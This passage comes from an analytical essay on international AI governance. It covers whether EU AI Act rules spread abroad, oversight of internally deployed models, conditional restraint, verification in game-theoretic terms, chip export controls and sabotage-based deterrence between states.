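Some compliance costs also grow with the number of users. Facebook, for example, had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to one report from 2021. If a rule requires human supervision of an AI system, a company may hire supervisors only for the countries that require them. But this could hurt its reputation, because customers and employees may object if it gives some countries a less safe product. Nestlé has faced such criticism over its goods in developing countries.

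*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views on how well this applies to the AI Act. On one view, the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere, whereas an AI lab can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full safety documents. On the other view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so labs that sign the code will follow it worldwide.

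Both views may be right about different duties. Extra documents for European customers do little for r1, but a test that makes a lab fix its model protects everyone the model might harm. But the code binds only the labs that sign it, which limits how far it can spread.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI companies still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies, but only Mistral, a European company, explicitly mentions the AI Act. This is weak evidence about safety, because a company that improved its testing would be unlikely to say so in its privacy policy. The study also predates the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

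### Models that stay inside the lab

The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting to sell something, so, like sales rules in general, it may not cover models that a lab uses only internally.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a lab uses only internally. Even if it doesn't, rules that change how a lab trains all its models may benefit the internal ones too. But the lab could use an early version internally before adding the safeguards that customers get.

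If half of the danger comes from models the rules don't reach, the chance of alignment abroad rises by 1.5 points instead of 3, and the country is still about 0.37 worse off than under lax rules.

A government could influence how a lab behaves internally by making access to its market depend on that behavior. For example, it might refuse to let a lab sell anything in the country unless inspectors can see the models its researchers use. The lab would have a financial reason to accept if the inspections cost it less than it earns there. But the threat of losing those sales would be weakest close to AGI, when the danger is greatest, because a lab that expects to reach AGI within months may care more about its lead than about a year's sales there.

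Siegmann and Anderljung warn that research would probably leave the EU if the Act directly covered research and development. The United States has many more labs than the EU, so it has to weigh better oversight of internal models against a greater risk of losing labs.

### Why rules may fragment

Lancieri and colleagues don't expect a Brussels effect for AI. They extend their game-theory model of governments and companies to several countries and find that the outcome depends mainly on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling the same product everywhere.

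If companies can adapt their products cheaply, different national rules can coexist, as they do in consumer protection. If the differences are expensive but governments want similar things, they may agree on common rules, as competition authorities did when they set up international bodies after conflicting merger reviews became costly. The Brussels effect occurs when companies adopt the strictest rules themselves and other governments don't object. If governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost, the market fragments, as when Google and Meta withdrew services from several countries because of rules on online content.

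Lancieri and colleagues predict that AI regulation will fragment, with occasional cooperation. Governments increasingly treat AI as a national security matter, so they may accept worse models at home in return for an advantage over rivals. The cost of developing separate models could still push allies such as the United States and Europe towards common rules, partly to isolate China. A broader agreement would require governments to see AI as a threat to humanity that justifies safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

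This prediction seems stronger for rules on data and content than for safety tests. Two countries' rules clash only if one forbids what the other requires. USB-C spread easily because no government required Apple's old charger, and governments similarly have little reason to forbid a lab from testing its models more carefully. A lab may therefore apply one country's safety tests everywhere, even if it needs separate data centres and content filters.

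Fragmentation would still weaken the effect on r1 by reducing the number of foreign labs that sell in the regulating country. If those labs accounted for a quarter of foreign labs' total chance of coming first instead of half, the same rules would raise the chance of alignment abroad by 1.5 percentage points instead of 3. A lab that works mainly for its own government may have no foreign sales to lose.

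### Which laws other governments copied

Rules can also spread when other governments write them into law. Siegmann and Anderljung describe several reasons a government might do this. It may think a foreign law is well made, encounter it in international negotiations, or want easier trade with the country that passed it. Companies that already comply everywhere may also lobby for the same rules abroad, so that local competitors bear the same costs.

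*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 paper, predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread, especially to countries that trade heavily with the EU. It considered China more likely than the US federal government to copy the Act, since Chinese laws on data protection, chemicals and hazardous substances had already drawn on European models. It also described California as a plausible route into American law because the state had passed data protection laws similar to the GDPR.

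By the summer of 2026, other countries had copied the Act's approach to everyday uses much more than its approach to powerful models. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier lab, including the EU. Governments outside the EU adopted the Act's category of high-risk uses, but none adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea came closest, with a computation threshold and binding duties to assess risks.

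The paper is inconsistent about whether Korean law requires developers to evaluate their models. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty to do so, but a later section counts an article of Korea's law as such a duty.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had a total of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, but only six of these provisions were binding. All the provisions that address loss of control before a model's release came from the EU. Bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil would place compulsory duties on developers, but none had become law by the end of July.

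CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* also finds that few countries are copying the EU's AI rules. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, though analysts doubt it can enforce them, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. A copied law has little effect on r1 if nobody checks whether labs obey it.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, contrasts the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and governments learn from each other. Experimentalism fits the mixed record better than the idea of a single European template. It also means the EU can help by showing which tests work, even if no other government copies its definitions.

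American legislators seem to have borrowed more from each other than from the EU. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress uses the same threshold. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also impose similar duties, such as publishing safety policies. SB 53 bases its duties on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", which Schwab and colleagues note have no direct counterpart in the EU's law.

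Similar laws don't prove that one caused the other, since governments may be responding to the same problem, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out.

It also matters which jurisdiction copies the rules. For Europe, a California law can raise r1 directly because it covers labs that might build the first AGI. If those labs account for half the chance that a foreign lab gets there first, and the law raises each one's chance of succeeding at alignment by two percentage points, r1 rises by one point. In the earlier example, a one-point rise was worth about 0.44 to a jurisdiction that is mainly a market.

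When a country without labs copies another country's rules, it helps mainly by enlarging the regulated market. The lab that would rather give up a market worth 3 than change its training would stay if a neighbour with a market worth 4 copied the rules. Withdrawing from both countries would leave the lab with 26, while selling one compliant version everywhere would earn it about 29.7. Small countries can therefore gain influence over foreign labs by adopting the same rules, even though none of them could do much alone.

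### Laxer rules spread too

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" was unlikely because they didn't expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* uses the same phrase for the spread of American deregulation, which they hadn't considered. After Trump's January 2025 order, European leaders debated whether to slow the AI Act, and some feared that the United States would leave Europe behind.

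The American government has also pressured other governments directly. Abiri reports that Trump threatened to withdraw from international AI agreements and urged allies to deregulate. At the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. This pressure may explain only part of the EU's move to simplify its rules, since a new Commission had also promised to make Europe more competitive.

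Washington has had less success with its own states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. California and New York therefore kept the power to regulate labs while the federal government was moving away from regulation.

If a country's strict rules make a rival government fear for its own industry, that government may loosen its rules and lower r1. In the evidence here, governments deregulate mainly in response to competitors with laxer rules, so a strict country has reason to worry more about its neighbours' lax rules than about how rivals will react to its strict ones.

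### Promises that depend on a rival

A country that fears being the only one to hold back can make its restraint conditional, for example by passing a law that limits training only while a rival enforces a similar limit.

How well this works depends on the game. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives payoffs for the stag hunt, a coordination game. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. The table applies these payoffs to AI rules and adds a conditional law, assuming for now that the country can see what its rival is doing and react at once.

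| The country's rules | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0 |
| Strict only if the rival holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Lax | 2 | 1 |

The country can expect to do better with unconditional strict rules than with lax ones only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. A conditional law is better than lax rules if there is any chance that the rival will hold back, because the country loses nothing if the rival races. The rival also has a good reason to hold back, since its payoff is 3 if it does and 1 if both race.

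*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a game of this kind, which it calls a trust dilemma. If each government would rather hold back than win a dangerous race, each mainly needs assurance that the others will hold back too.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, assurance is not enough. Each country chooses once, before it can see what the other has done, so its law can respond only to a promise. If the country holds back, a rival that promised to do the same does better by breaking its promise, just as a player in the fishing example gets 4 instead of 3 by cheating on a careful partner. The country knows this, so it has no reason to rely on the promise.

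Conditional laws never take effect if each country waits for the other to begin, so both need the same starting date. They also do nothing for safety while the rival refuses to reciprocate. A clear leader that would gain by holding back alone, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, should adopt basic safety rules at once and make only its more burdensome restrictions conditional.

### What verification adds

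Verification lets a country base its rules on what its rival does rather than what the rival promises. If the country catches cheating early enough, it can resume racing before it has lost much ground.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, let d be the chance that the country catches a cheating rival in time. A rival that is caught gets 2, the same as if both had raced from the start, and one that escapes detection gets 4. Cheating therefore yields 4 − 2d on average, compared with 3 for keeping the promise, so the rival does better by keeping it if d is above 0.5.

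False alarms raise the detection rate that inspectors need. If they wrongly accuse an honest rival 20 per cent of the time, and both countries then resume racing, honesty is worth only 2.8. Inspectors must catch more than 60 per cent of violations in that case. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why inspectors don't need to catch every violation and why a system that often accuses honest countries is dangerous.

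Detecting cheating quickly matters as much as detecting it accurately. Suppose a country is four months ahead of its rival and its rules halve its speed. It loses half a month of its lead for every month that the rival secretly races, so it has eight months to detect the cheating before the rival catches up. With a one-month lead, it would have only two. Verification is therefore easiest to rely on while the lead is still large.

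Some promises are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can count chips, especially if the chips report their location. It is harder to judge whether a lab did its safety tests honestly. Inspectors inside the lab could do this, but they would also learn how advanced its models are. Armstrong and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can be dangerous, so inspectors might do better to publish only whether a lab complies.

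### Restraint in 2026

Companies' promises in 2026 show how much the conditions attached to them matter. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

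Anthropic's new promise depends on a competitor's position rather than its behaviour. Anthropic is released from the promise if a competitor catches up, which protects it from falling behind. But it doesn't promise restraint in return if a competitor slows down, so the promise gives competitors no reason to be careful.

In September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

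OpenAI therefore matched the step that would slow it least, hosting evaluators. A lab can do this alone without much delay and without losing the lead. Coordinating the pace is harder because a lab that slows down falls behind if others don't. Still, evaluators could supply some of the verification that a later agreement on pace would need, provided that the labs let them report what they find.

The White House accord gives its signatories common deadlines, which reduces the fear that only one of them will bear the burden. But it covers the companies' internal controls, not how fast they develop AI. In early December the first deadline had not yet arrived, so it was unclear whether the companies would keep even these promises.

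Governments had gone less far. In September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios. A channel can help in a coordination game by stopping one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't replace verification in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government had promised to slow its labs if the other did.

### Chip controls

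A country that controls advanced chips can slow rivals without their consent. Lancieri and colleagues explain that money alone can't quickly create new suppliers, because nearly all the people who can design these chips work for a handful of firms and few companies know how to build the factories.

In the partial exit case, strict rules reduce the home labs' chance of coming first from 0.3 to 0.1. If chip controls slow foreign labs enough to raise that chance to 0.2, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 0.815 to 0.83. The country is then 0.27 better off than it was under lax rules without the controls.

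But the country could combine the controls with lax rules. If this raised its chance of coming first from 0.3 to 0.4, its expected payoff would be −1.88, compared with −2.34 under strict rules with controls. The strict rules would still make the world slightly safer, with a 0.83 chance of a safe outcome against 0.82. So controls make strict rules less of a sacrifice, but a government that considers only its own payoff may use the controls to race.

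The controls may also lead foreign labs to cut corners. If that lowered their chance of alignment by just 0.8 points, it would cancel the country's gain of 0.27.

A government could reduce these dangers by selling chips to foreign labs that accept inspections instead of banning sales outright. This would give the labs a reason to become safer, which would raise r1 directly, and the government could stop deliveries to any lab that broke the terms. It works only while the labs still need the chips. If a long ban pushed a rival to make its own, the government would lose leverage it might need for a later agreement.

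### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a more forceful kind of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because it expects the other to retaliate.

The threat could restrain a rival that no law can reach, but it requires each side to recognise a bid for dominance. This is harder than recognising a nuclear attack, because a large training run might serve a commercial product, a weapon or an attempt at superintelligence. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide its data centres, which makes verification harder.

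In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of striking first, and finds that each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

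His result for repeated play differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, who found that the threat of future punishment can sustain restraint. That threat deters less if one breakthrough or strike could end the game before the punishment comes.

In Root's final model, the countries also face growing shared risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI, which can make cooperation possible. The fishing payoffs can illustrate this. Suppose each country's sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by x, because it causes accidents or drives projects into secrecy. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival then gets 4 − x instead of 3. If the rival is already sabotaging it, joining in gives the country 2 − 2x instead of 1 − x. When x is above 1, the country does better in both cases if it refrains.

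That assumes each act of sabotage adds to the danger. If the first act did all the shared damage, a country already under attack would still gain by retaliating, and the two could stay stuck sabotaging each other.

The risk of war can outweigh the benefit of sabotage even for a country that is certain to lose the race. In the base example, a country with no labs left has an expected value of −4.80. If sabotaging foreign projects restored its original 30 per cent chance of coming first, with lax rules at home, its expected value would rise by 2.19 to −2.61. If a war would lower that value by 100, sabotage is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of war by less than about 2.2 percentage points.

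Sabotage becomes more tempting if a foreign winner would dominate everyone. With B at −20, the gain from sabotage is 7.95, so the country would accept almost 8 points of added risk. But foreign labs might rebuild hastily and in secret. If this lowered their chance of alignment from 0.80 to 0.75 in the original example, the gain would shrink from 2.19 to 0.65.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience could include defences that make a country harder to dominate if it comes second. If such defences raised B from −20 to 4, the country would accept about 2 points of added war risk to sabotage its rivals, down from almost 8.
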